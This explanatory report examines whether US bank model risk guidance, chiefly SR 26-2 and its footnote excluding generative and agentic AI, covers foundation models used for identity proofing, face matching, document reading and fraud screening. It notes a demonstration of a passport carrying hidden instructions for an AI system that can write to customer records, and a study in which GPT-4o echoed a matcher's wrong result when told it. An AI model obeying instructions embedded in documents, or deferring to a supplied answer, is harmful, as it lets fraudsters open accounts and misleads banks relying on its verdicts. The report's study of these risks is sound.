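# Whether bank model risk supervision can handle foundation models in authentication and fraud decisions

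## How banks check identity, stop fraud and supervise their models

Model risk supervision is the part of bank oversight that deals with harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. It developed around statistical models, such as those that estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Banks also use models to decide who may open an account, who may access one and which payments to stop. Some of those decisions can now involve foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, usually by a company other than the bank. Multimodal foundation models accept images or sound as well as text, so they can assess a photograph of a driving licence or an email that a customer has forwarded. Whether oversight designed for the older models can catch the newer ones' mistakes depends on what the bank is deciding, how it counts errors and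 what its supervisor has the power to demand.

### Three decisions

Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is who they say they are, usually when they open an account. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks the work into steps. The checker determines that the claimed details point to one unique person, then confirms that the evidence, such as a passport, is genuine and that the key details are accurate. The checker then confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant, which in a remote application often means comparing a live picture of the face with the portrait on the document. NIST wrote the guidelines for federal agencies, and banks may choose to follow them. A bank's duty to identify its customers comes from separate regulation, the Customer Identification Program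 requirements.

Authentication happens after identity proofing, and far more often. When someone wants to use an existing account, the bank checks that they are its rightful user. NIST's *Glossary* describes this as the user proving control of something already tied to the account. It may be something the user knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a face or voice. Authentication cannot correct a mistake in identity proofing. A thief who opened the account under a stolen name has the right password and phone, so they will pass every time.

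Banks screen payments for fraud before releasing them, because a genuine customer who has logged in properly may still be sending money to a swindler. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* recommend a similar check for identity services, called "transaction analytics", in which software examines locations, network addresses and the pace of activity for anything unusual. Payment screening uses similar signals, along with the customer's past payments and what the bank knows about the recipient.

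The bank can accept a case, refuse it or refer it to a person. Referral matters most where the software has a known weakness. If a search of enrolled faces suggests that an applicant already has an account under another name, NIST forbids the service to reject the applicant until a person has reviewed the match, because it may be a twin. NIST also recommends offering a "trusted referee", a trained member of staff, to people who fail automated fraud checks online. For a payment, referral usually means holding the money while someone contacts the customer, which has to happen quickly.

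### Two error rates and a threshold

The false accept rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that the system lets through. The false reject rate is the share of honest attempts that it stops, by refusing them or flagging them for review. For document checks, NIST calculates the first as the share of processed forgeries judged valid, and the second as the share of processed genuine documents judged invalid. Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are correct, because that also depends on how common fraud is.

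A hypothetical bank receives 1,000,000 remote account applications a year, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent applications, or 4,750, and misses 250, a false accept rate of 5%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 995,000 honest applications, or 9,950. About 32% of its 14,700 flags are therefore correct, and a reviewer would see about two honest applicants for every fraudster.

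The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any fraud detector, and the rarer fraud is, the smaller the share of alarms that are right. If the bank ran an equally accurate detector on 1,000,000 logins, of which only 100 were fraudulent, it would catch 95 of the fraudulent logins and wrongly flag 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

Human reviewers see only the applications the detector flags, so they can't catch the 250 it missed, which the bank accepted without review. Someone who sets out to deceive the detector is trying to get an application accepted the same way.

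Most detectors produce a score, and the bank chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. With two thresholds, it can accept applications that score below the lower one, refuse those above the upper one and refer those in between. Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table shows how this might look for the same detector and million applications, with the worked example in the middle row.

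| Threshold for a flag | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (catches 98%, flags 3% of honest applicants) | 4,900 | 100 | 29,850 | 14% |
| Worked example (95% and 1%) | 4,750 | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
| Higher (85% and 0.2%) | 4,250 | 750 | 1,990 | 68% |

Moving from the middle row to the top row catches another 150 frauds but flags another 19,900 honest people, about 133 for each extra fraud caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a fraudulent account costs and how badly the bank treats the people it flags, so no statistical test can settle it. The bank can miss fewer frauds and flag fewer honest people at the same time only if it has a better detector or better information.

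Published limits allow many errors. NIST allows automated document checks a false accept rate and a false reject rate of up to 10% each. If every fraudulent applicant in the example used a forged document, a check that only just met both limits would pass 500 forgeries and reject 99,500 honest people. The limits for face comparison are much stricter, at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100, but a system at the second limit would still fail to match 9,950 of the honest applicants.

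An average error rate can also hide poor performance for a particular group. NIST requires one fixed threshold for everyone and allows no demographic group's error rate to exceed the overall rate by more than a quarter. For example, if the face match rejects 0.6% of all genuine users, it may reject no more than 0.75% of genuine older users.

These rates measure performance only on the test cases. A detector that misses 5% of last year's fraud may miss a much larger share of a new kind, particularly if the attacker can try several inputs and keep the one that works.

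### Scorecards and foundation models

The traditional tool for such decisions is a fraud scorecard, which gives points to each fact on a fixed list about an application and adds them up to produce a score. Several of the checks that NIST recommends would fit on the list: whether the phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long the phone account has existed, and whether the postal address is a virtual PO box. Developers set the points by studying past applications whose outcomes the bank knows.

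Supervisors wrote their guidance with tools like statistically derived scorecards in mind. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), issued jointly with the other two federal bank supervisors, describes a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A scorecard fits that description well. A reviewer can list every input, vary one at a time and see how the score changes.

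Unlike a scorecard, which accepts only set fields such as the age of a phone account, a foundation model has no fixed list of inputs. The bank might give it a photograph of a licence, a utility bill and a covering letter, and no two applicants will send the same thing. Anything in these documents can affect the model's answer, including details the bank never thought to ask about and details an applicant added to influence it.

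A foundation model also differs in its output, which is typically free text, such as "the document looks genuine, but the typeface of the birth date is unusual". Someone has to turn that text into a decision to accept, refuse or refer the case. The bank can instruct the model to give a number, but that number is not necessarily a calibrated score, where about 80% of cases scored 80 are fraudulent. The bank can still measure the two error rates by counting wrong decisions. The threshold is harder to find, and a small change in the bank's instructions to the model may move it.

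A bank can test a scorecard for account applications on the one task it performs. The same foundation model might both read identity documents and summarise fraud alerts, and good results on one task are weak evidence that it will do well on the other.

Banks have long depended on outside vendors for scorecards, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or methodology behind its product. Foundation models increase this dependence. A bank that buys a scorecard can usually still see its inputs, and can compare the scores with its own fraud records. The maker of a foundation model trained it on a vast body of material for thousands of customers, few of them banks, and may replace it with a new version on its own schedule.

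### Supervisors, examiners, rules and guidance

A bank supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks are run safely and obey the law. In the United States, three federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that are its members, and the holding companies that own banks. The agencies employ examiners, who read a bank's files, question its staff and write up what is wrong. Examiners mostly judge how well the bank has tested its models rather than repeat the tests.

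Supervisors' power to insist on a practice depends on whether it is set out in a regulation or in guidance. A regulation has "the force and effect of law", as the Federal Reserve noted in a Federal Register rule (2021). Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice, and the FDIC's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* confirms that it does not have the force of law. SR 26-2 is guidance, and in it the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They keep the right to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice".

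That phrase has had a binding definition at two of the three agencies since November 2, 2026, when a joint OCC and FDIC rule took effect. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have materially harmed the bank already or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or expose the deposit insurance fund to a material risk of loss. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) lists cease-and-desist orders, civil penalties and the loss of deposit insurance as possible consequences.

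Examiners have a milder tool, the "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that they expect to reach the bank's board. They can issue one if an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or if the bank has actually broken a banking law. For anything less, the OCC lets examiners offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

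If each of the 250 frauds missed by the bank with a million applications costs it $4,000, the bank loses $1 million a year. That is trivial for a bank with more than $30 billion in assets, the size for which the agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant. An examiner who thought the detector was poor would probably have to cite a violation of law, such as the customer identification requirements, or make only an observation. The 9,950 honest applicants hardly count, because the test concerns the bank's finances.

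Critics of the rule objected that supervisors who wait until material harm is likely will often act too late and will miss unlikely but very costly events. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks and can still make observations about weak policies and procedures. That answer is reasonable for ordinary fraud, which occurs at a fairly steady rate, but weaker when an attacker can reuse one discovery. Someone who finds a kind of altered image that the detector always accepts can submit it a thousand times, and the bank could not have predicted this from last year's losses.

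Examiners also have their own guide to AI, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 and titled after the agency's new name for artificial intelligence. In the full text, the OCC (2026) includes payments and fraud detection among the uses covered, and asks examiners to apply judgement in light of the bank's size, complexity and risk profile. The guide creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

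### Validation and effective challenge

Examiners rely heavily on the bank's own validation, which is the review of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve divides validation into parts, including conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions, data and development testing, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, because customers, products and markets change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, though an urgent business need may justify using it sooner under tighter limits.

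For the example detector, a validator would ask where the 95% and the 1% came from. Outcomes analysis can answer only partly, because the bank discovers a missed fraud when the account goes bad, which may take months, and some cases will look like ordinary unpaid debts. If the bank refuses flagged applicants, it may never learn which of them were honest. Both rates are therefore estimates, and they are least reliable for cases the bank has not followed up.

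Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve wants it throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring, and warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that build models and those that validate them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on fraud losses will want a low threshold, and one paid for new accounts will want a high one, so neither should have the final say on the threshold. Standing matters as much as independence, because if a reviewer proves that the detector fails on a common type of licence but nobody is obliged to listen, the bank will go on using it.

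## Where general multimodal models enter identity checks and fraud decisions

Anyone validating or challenging a model first needs to know which part of a decision it makes. Opening an account remotely involves a series of judgements, and a general multimodal model could make one of them or nearly all of them.

### Opening an account

Suppose someone uses a phone to apply for a bank account. The bank's app asks for a photograph of their driving licence and a short video of their face. Software in the app, often from an identity-check supplier, rejects blurred or badly lit images and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera.

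It then reads the licence. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into text, and another program identifies the name, birth date and licence number. Older systems typically need a template for each type of document, but a vision-language model, a multimodal model that takes images and text, can look for the fields without one. Banks can also combine the two methods. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), a study of customer checks in industry, compares a system that first runs OCR and picks out the relevant pages with one that gives the model the whole file.

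The next step is to compare the portrait on the licence with the face in the video. A dedicated face matcher converts each face into an embedding, a set of numbers that captures its distinguishing features, and measures how similar the two embeddings are. The bank or its supplier chooses how similar they must be to count as a match. A general model instead receives both pictures and is asked whether they show the same person.

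The bank also checks the applicant's details against outside records, such as credit files, phone accounts and sanctions lists. These checks will often reveal a birth date the software misread, but if the applicant stole someone else's details, everything may match.

Rules or a scoring model then combine the results into a decision to accept, refuse or refer the applicant. To accept someone, the system creates a customer record, opens the account and issues a card. In *The New KYC Threat Model*, a blog post for the identity-check supplier Incode, Simonchik (2026) writes that most identity systems concentrate their controls on image capture, face matching, watchlists, policy rules and the final threshold. Simonchik argues that a gap opens when text from a document goes straight to an AI system that can also write to the customer database, as in a recent security demonstration with a passport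 containing hidden instructions.

### Reader, judge and agent

A multimodal model acts as a reader when it extracts data from a document. It acts as a judge when it gives a score or verdict, such as whether two faces match, and as an agent when it looks things up and takes action. The bank has different ways to catch mistakes in each role.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Later controls that could catch an error |
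|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | A photograph of a licence, bill or cheque | A name, birth date, address or document number | Check digits and barcodes; outside records; the applicant's own confirmation |
| Judge | Two faces, a document, or a payment with the customer's history | A verdict, score or written assessment | A separate detector; human review of flagged cases; complaints and losses |
| Agent | A case, a goal and access to databases or other tools | A search, a changed record, an opened account or a released payment | Approval before the action takes effect; limits on access; logs and reversal |

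A model's errors in reading a document are the easiest to catch, because the correct information usually exists somewhere else. A passport number has a check digit, for example, so a single misread character will usually make the check fail. These controls test only whether the model copied the document correctly, so a forged licence with a real person's details will pass all of them if the model reads it accurately.

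A model used as a judge may have no independent record of the right answer to be checked against, and nobody reviews the cases it passes. An agent's mistake may have moved money before anyone reads the log, so the most useful control applies before the agent acts.

A model's role depends on how the bank uses its output. If the bank automatically accepts every applicant whose details match a credit file, a model that only copies out those details strongly influences who gets an account.

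### A flagged payment and a phone call

When a customer sends money, a fast scoring model and rules screen the payment first. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes how a language model could judge the payments this screening flags as risky or ambiguous. The research used data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange where Tan was an intern. The language model receives the payment, up to 15 earlier ones and a summary of how quickly they followed each other. It returns a risk level from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 blocks the payment. A short list of rules can then block some payments rated 3 or release some rated 4.

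The surrounding software matters as much as the model here. If the software can't interpret the language model's answer, it lets the payment through. That protects customers from a technical fault, but it can also release a fraudulent payment. A validator who tested only the model's well-formed answers would miss this risk.

Tan and colleagues supply only text from transaction records. A multimodal model could also read an invoice or a screenshot that the customer sends when the bank queries a payment. If the bank also let the model release the money, the same model would read the evidence, assess the payment and carry it out.

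On a bank's phone line, the model might transcribe what the caller says, decide whether it sounds like fraud, and transfer the call or change the account. The caller can correct a bad transcription if the system reads it back. Authentication lacks this safeguard, because an impostor has no reason to report being wrongly accepted.

Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed one multilingual set of recordings with 84% word accuracy and another, made up of 1- to 15-second clips, with 72%. Three smaller models with publicly available weights did worse on both. Elobaid did not test whether the models could match a voice to a known speaker, which voice authentication requires.

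### What banks and suppliers have put into use

The British bank Starling used Google's Gemini models to build Scam Intelligence, a tool for its customers. Customers can upload images of items and ads from online marketplaces and receive guidance within seconds, according to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK-first AI tool to combat scams* (2025). Gemini looks for warning signs such as a suspiciously low price, according to Google Cloud's account of the project. American Banker's *Starling rolls out new AI scam advisor tool* reports that Starling's own system produces the final risk assessment. The tool is a live use of a general multimodal model against fraud, but it gives advice and the customer decides whether to pay.

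SouthState Correspondent's *Utilizing Agentic AI for Account Opening*, from a US bank's website for other banks, lists identity capture and document verification among the account-opening tasks that AI already helps with in production. "AI" could cover many kinds of software, including dedicated face matchers. Incode's account is more specific. Simonchik reports that the company's document-fraud product uses a vision-language model to judge documents, alongside behavioural signals and device checks.

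NatWest, another British bank, has built a chat agent that questions customers and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deployed. The performance figures come from about 3,000 simulated cases and from tests by the bank's experts, so they do not show how the agent performs with customers. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it classified the simulated cases 30.6% more accurately than the older phone-menu system. The gain in the experts' tests was 16%. The simulated customers were language models working from old call transcripts, and they may have been easier to understand than a person who has just lost their savings. The agent handles only text, so its results do not cover pictures or speech.

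The US financial company Chime uses voicebots and chatbots for 70% of its support interactions, and the voicebots resolve about 66% of calls from customers who choose self-service, according to Bain's *What It Takes to Build the AI Native Modern Bank*. These figures measure customer service, and a resolved call may not have required a difficult authentication decision.

There is much less public evidence of general multimodal models comparing customers' faces in live use, or opening accounts without a person's approval. Tan and colleagues obtained their fraud detection results by replaying past transactions and left a trial alongside live decisions to future work.

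General multimodal models also differ from foundation models trained only on transactions. A transaction model learns patterns in payment records, such as amounts, times and recipients. It cannot read a licence or an email, so it avoids many of the problems that open-ended inputs create. A payment company's success with a transaction model would therefore be weak evidence that a general multimodal model could do the same work safely.

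### Matching faces

NIST's continuing evaluation of face recognition software is the usual benchmark for specialised matchers. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system missed 0.07% of genuine matches on visa photographs when its threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The leading system on harder images from border kiosks missed 3.4% when its threshold allowed one in 100,000. If the visa result held for the hypothetical bank's 995,000 honest applicants, the matcher would fail to recognise about 700 of them.

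Some suppliers' face matchers rank well below the leading system, and a supplier's rank can change between versions. An Entrust matcher ranked 178th in one category of NIST's face recognition evaluation in January 2026, up from 289th for its previous version, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. A bank therefore needs results for the exact version it is buying.

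General models have done much worse in direct comparisons. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The first three rows below come from that paper, and the last comes from Sony and colleagues, who compared embeddings produced by general models.

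| Test | Best general model | Best specialised matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs (LFW), 6,000 pairs: correct answers | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Photographs with a 30-year age gap (AgeDB-30), 6,000 pairs: correct answers | 68.5% | 98.3% |
| Four ethnic groups (RFW), 24,000 pairs: correct answers | 69.5% | 98.4% |
| 50,000 people (part of WebFace42M): genuine pairs matched at one false match in 10,000 | 50.2% | 99.3% |

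The last row is closest to the test that matters for a bank, because its false match rate is set at NIST's limit. At that rate, the best general model would fail to match about 495,000 of the 995,000 honest applicants, while the specialised matcher would miss about 7,000. These figures are only illustrative, since web photographs differ from licence portraits and phone videos.

Commercial models are stronger than most open ones, though the published tests are small. In Elobaid's face comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 90% of the time overall, but 80.1% of the time for Asian women. Its error rate for Asian women was therefore about twice the overall rate, while NIST allows a rate up to 25% above the overall one. Elobaid used 120 samples for each group, too few to measure the gap precisely, but a gap that large would be a reason for a bank to run a bigger test before using the model.

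A test on a few thousand face pairs cannot show that a system meets NIST's limit on false matches. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, points out that the LFW test has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a system that made one false match in 10,000 would average fewer than one error on it. A validator would need far more pairs to distinguish that system from one several times worse.

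General models can also make it difficult to set a threshold. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine open models for a similarity score between 0 and 100. One returned only two different scores across the whole test. Only four gave scores varied enough to set a limit of one false match in 1,000, which is ten times looser than NIST's limit. The models also performed much better with many photographs of each person, whereas an applicant's licence carries only one. Qwen2-VL-7B's equal error rate, the error rate when false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was 8.5% on a dataset with a median of nine images per person and 34.4% with a median of three.

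The face-matching tests may understate what newer models can do, because they mostly used small open models, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer current. On a different task, spotting AI-made portraits, no model beat young adults in June 2026, but two new ones did in July, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). A bank should test the model it plans to use, and it has little reason to replace a dedicated matcher until that model has strong results at a strict false match limit.

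### Reading documents

General models are better suited to reading printed text, but results depend heavily on the material. Large multimodal models come close to human accuracy on clean documents, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of systems for reading business forms. The synthetic Chinese identity documents used in *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025) are much tidier than a photograph of a worn licence taken in poor light. They come in four formats, including spreadsheets, and each lists invented names and 18-digit identity numbers for 10 to 30 people.

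Results can be far worse on difficult pages. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that the best vision-language system reached about 48% character accuracy on historical documents, far below ordinary OCR. Another inserted so many wrong characters that its score on one type of document was negative. A system built for reading documents did best. Banks rarely handle historical sources, but they do receive faded, creased and badly scanned papers.

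*Beyond Accuracy* warns that public rankings report accuracy on carefully selected, well-aligned scans. Its own test includes eleven systems and 3,748 synthetic cheques, from which the systems must extract the payee, amount, date and bank. For a bank, accuracy on whole fields is more informative than accuracy on characters. A model that misread one character in 1,000 at random would get nearly 2% of 18-digit identity numbers wrong. Check digits would catch many of those mistakes, but names and addresses have no check digits.

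### Classifying fraud

Language models detect fraud poorly when given a single transaction and no examples. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested six open models on 8,000 transactions from each of four public datasets. On IEEE-CIS, the dataset with the most detailed records, the largest model caught 8% of the fraud, and only 3% of its flags were right. When it was also given 20 similar past transactions with their outcomes, it caught 68% of the fraud, and 64% of its flags were right. The best specialised model caught 76%, and 88% of its flags were right.

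The later Coinbase study used stronger commercial models and 16,140 transactions from nine weeks, of which 813 were fraudulent. It compared the models with CatBoost, a specialised model that combines many decision trees. Tan and colleagues published only the differences from CatBoost's results, and the table gives these differences in percentage points. Sonnet is a model from Anthropic.

| System | Share of flags that are right | Fraud caught | Fraud caught by value |
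|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, periodically retrained | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with recent payments | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with recent payments and added rules | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 |
| Sonnet 5, with recent payments | −11.9 | −17.2 | −30.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the customer's recent history and the added rules. An offline language model proposed the rules, and ordinary software checked them against past outcomes. The full system blocked more payments than CatBoost, 6.08% against 5%. When Tan and colleagues set the retrained CatBoost to block the same number, the full system still scored higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample included all the confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so the results do not show what error rates a live system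 would have.

Sonnet 5 caught less fraud than Sonnet 4.6, and the newer Opus and GPT models also caught less than the versions they replaced. A bank that accepts a supplier's upgrade based on general benchmarks could make its fraud detection worse, even if it changes nothing else.

### The case for using them

The strongest practical argument for using a general model is that it can attempt cases nobody has built a system for. SouthState Correspondent notes that account-opening documents vary by product, state and type of business. A bank may see some of them only a few times a year, and it can ask a general model to read one without collecting examples first. But the bank will also have few past results to check the model's answers against.

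Some evidence suggests a similar advantage with new kinds of fraud. In the eighth week of the Coinbase data, attackers made a burst of small fraudulent payments. When every system blocked the same number of payments over the nine weeks, the language model system caught 34.5 percentage points more of that burst than the original CatBoost model, while periodic retraining added only 10.2 points. The language model system could compare each payment with those just before it and did not need confirmed examples of the attack.

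General models can also give reasons in ordinary language, which could help an investigator or a customer who wants to know why the bank refused them, but the reasons are not always reliable. In the study of public datasets, one model gave a fraudulent $12 payment a risk score of 2 and described its Gmail address as a sign of a reputable provider. After seeing similar past cases, it scored the payment 4 and listed the same address among the signs of fraud. An investigator who saw only one of these explanations might well have found it convincing.

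The wording of the request can matter even more. Sony and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 pairs of faces, including 100 that a specialised matcher had got wrong. When they told GPT-4o the matcher's result and asked it to explain why, it gave the right answer for only 16 of those 100. When they asked neutrally whether the faces matched, it got all 200 pairs right. The photographs came from the web and some may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the perfect score may overstate its accuracy. Even so, a bank that wants a second opinion from a general model should not give it the matcher's result.

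*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a language model that explains why one payment received a higher fraud score than similar past payments. A separate program checks the explanation against the recorded evidence before an analyst sees it. This check could catch an invented transaction or figure, but an explanation can describe the score accurately even when the score is wrong.

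Writing out reasons also slows the model down. In the Coinbase tests, the model normally returned only a risk level, which took a median of about 1.3 seconds. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the median rose to 47 seconds. That may be acceptable for a refused account application, but it is a long time to hold a card payment.

Finally, a bank could replace its separate systems for documents, messages and calls with one general model. It would then have fewer products to buy and connect, but a single weakness could affect several checks at once. Face matching offers a reason to keep separate systems. On one difficult dataset, Sony and colleagues combined the scores of a specialised matcher and a general model. At a limit of one false match in a million, the share of genuine pairs they matched rose from 73% to 83%, because the two systems made different mistakes.

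## What United States model risk guidance covers since 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers a dedicated face matcher but not a general multimodal model, even if both compare the same two photographs. Coverage depends mostly on a system's technology, and hardly at all on how much harm its mistakes could do.

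### The old definition and the new one

The Federal Reserve's covering letter for SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques ..." to turn input data into quantitative estimates. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the inputs could be partly or wholly qualitative, such as an expert's opinion, as long as the output was a number. A system that took in a photograph and returned a score easily fitted this definition.

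SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a note from another law firm, points out that a model must now be "complex" and that a method based only on mathematical theories no longer qualifies. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The table lists these changes and others that the two law firms describe.

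| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method applying statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A complex quantitative method applying statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned, because the guidance predates it | Outside the scope |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC; $1 billion at the FDIC | Most relevant above $30 billion |
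| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set schedule |
| Suppliers' models | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation and a contingency plan | An understanding of the model, monitoring and outcomes analysis |
| Legal status | Not binding, but written in terms of "supervisory expectations" | Not binding, and departing from it brings no criticism in itself |

Dropping the word "mathematical" might have put face matching outside the guidance, because a matcher measures the distance between two embeddings, which is closer to geometry than to statistics or economics. The agencies removed most of the doubt by adding that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

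The effect of dropping the sentence about qualitative inputs is harder to judge. Orrick suggests that some "qualitative-input approaches" may no longer need full model risk treatment. A photograph probably still counts as input data, because software receives it as a set of numbers for each pixel. A bank would have a better argument for leaving out a system that scores an investigator's written notes.

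Excluding fixed rules makes sense for a program that refuses every expired licence, but it can also leave part of a decision system outside the guidance. In the Coinbase study, SR 26-2 would cover the specialised model, CatBoost, but not the language model, and probably not the rules that could override the language model's ratings. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could leave the language model and those rules untested.

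The agencies also withdrew several related documents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, lists an examiners' booklet, a 1997 guide to credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The 2021 statement had settled some practical questions, for instance by confirming that a simple tool for flagging transactions on a single factor was not a model. Orrick notes that the agencies did not replace the statement.

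### Size and materiality

The $30 billion figure is a guide rather than a strict cut-off. Sullivan & Cromwell link it to the OCC's practice of supervising institutions below that size as community banks. The agencies accept that the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually widespread or complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. For example, it might well be relevant to a $10 billion online bank that opens every account remotely, but probably not to a branch-based bank of the same size that buys one identity check from a supplier, even if both use the same product.

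For the models it covers, SR 26-2 ties the amount of oversight to materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of a loan portfolio. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if its purpose includes helping the bank meet a regulatory requirement. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

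The frauds the hypothetical detector misses cost $1 million a year, so a bank could reasonably rate its exposure as low. But the detector influences every account the bank opens remotely, and it may help the bank meet its legal duty to identify customers. The agencies leave the bank to weigh these points. They also describe model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so the 9,950 honest applicants the detector wrongly flags matter mainly if losing them costs the bank money.

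The agencies advise banks to assess the risk of their models together as well as individually, because models may share data, assumptions or methods. SR 26-2 does not cover a multimodal model that reads documents, compares faces and assesses payments, although this advice would suit a bank that uses one, since one weakness could affect all three tasks.

### Footnote 3

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance in a footnote, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative models produce new material, such as text or images, and agentic models take actions to reach a goal. General multimodal models that answer in free text are generative, so the exclusion covers most of the new systems for identity checks and fraud decisions.

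The agencies add that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative AI is therefore still subject to general risk management expectations. That is right, but the footnote does not set any minimum controls.

Suppose two banks install the same multimodal model to check driving licences. One measures the model's error rates on its own applicants, has an independent team review the results, and repeats this work whenever the supplier changes the model. The other treats the model as ordinary purchased software, checks that it runs reliably, and accepts the supplier's accuracy figures. Both could truthfully say that their own governance practices guided them. SR 26-2 would not require the second bank to do more, even if an examiner thought it careless.

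The footnote also excludes foundation models from SR 26-2's advice on suppliers' products, although banks depend on suppliers more for these models than for covered models. For a covered model, the agencies recommend that a bank learn about the product's design, development data and performance, even if the supplier keeps some details secret, and check whether the product remains accurate and suitable for its purpose.

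### Three systems for the same check

The effect of the footnote is easiest to see with systems that do similar work. Each of the following compares the portrait on a licence with a picture of the applicant:

- An image encoder, which the bank does not alter, turns both pictures into embeddings. A statistical classifier, trained on pairs whose answers the bank knows, estimates the probability that they show the same person.
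- A generative multimodal model receives both pictures and an instruction to return a match score from 0 to 100.
- An agent compares the pictures, looks up the applicant's credit file and opens the account if it finds no problem.

| System | Under SR 11-7 | Under SR 26-2 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier | Covered | Covered | Whether it matters that the encoder came from a generative model |
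| Generative model returning a score | Probably covered | Outside | How to treat a covered model that uses the score |
| Agent that approves applications | Doubtful, because an approval is not a number | Outside | Where ordinary automation ends and agentic AI begins |

The encoder and classifier are the clearest case because they form a complex quantitative method, the classifier rests on statistical theory, and the output is an estimate. The system doesn't generate text or take action. The encoder's origin raises doubt, because developers can take the image-reading part of a generative model and use it separately. Sony and colleagues did something similar when they compared embeddings from general models. The agencies exclude generative "models" without discussing their parts. The exclusion is most sensibly read as depending on what the finished system does, which would keep this one inside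 the guidance.

On that reading, a bank that extracted embeddings from a foundation model and fitted a classifier to them would have a covered model, but a bank that asked the same foundation model a question in words would not. Yet the model that answers in words is usually harder to test, because its scores can be coarse and sensitive to the wording of the question.

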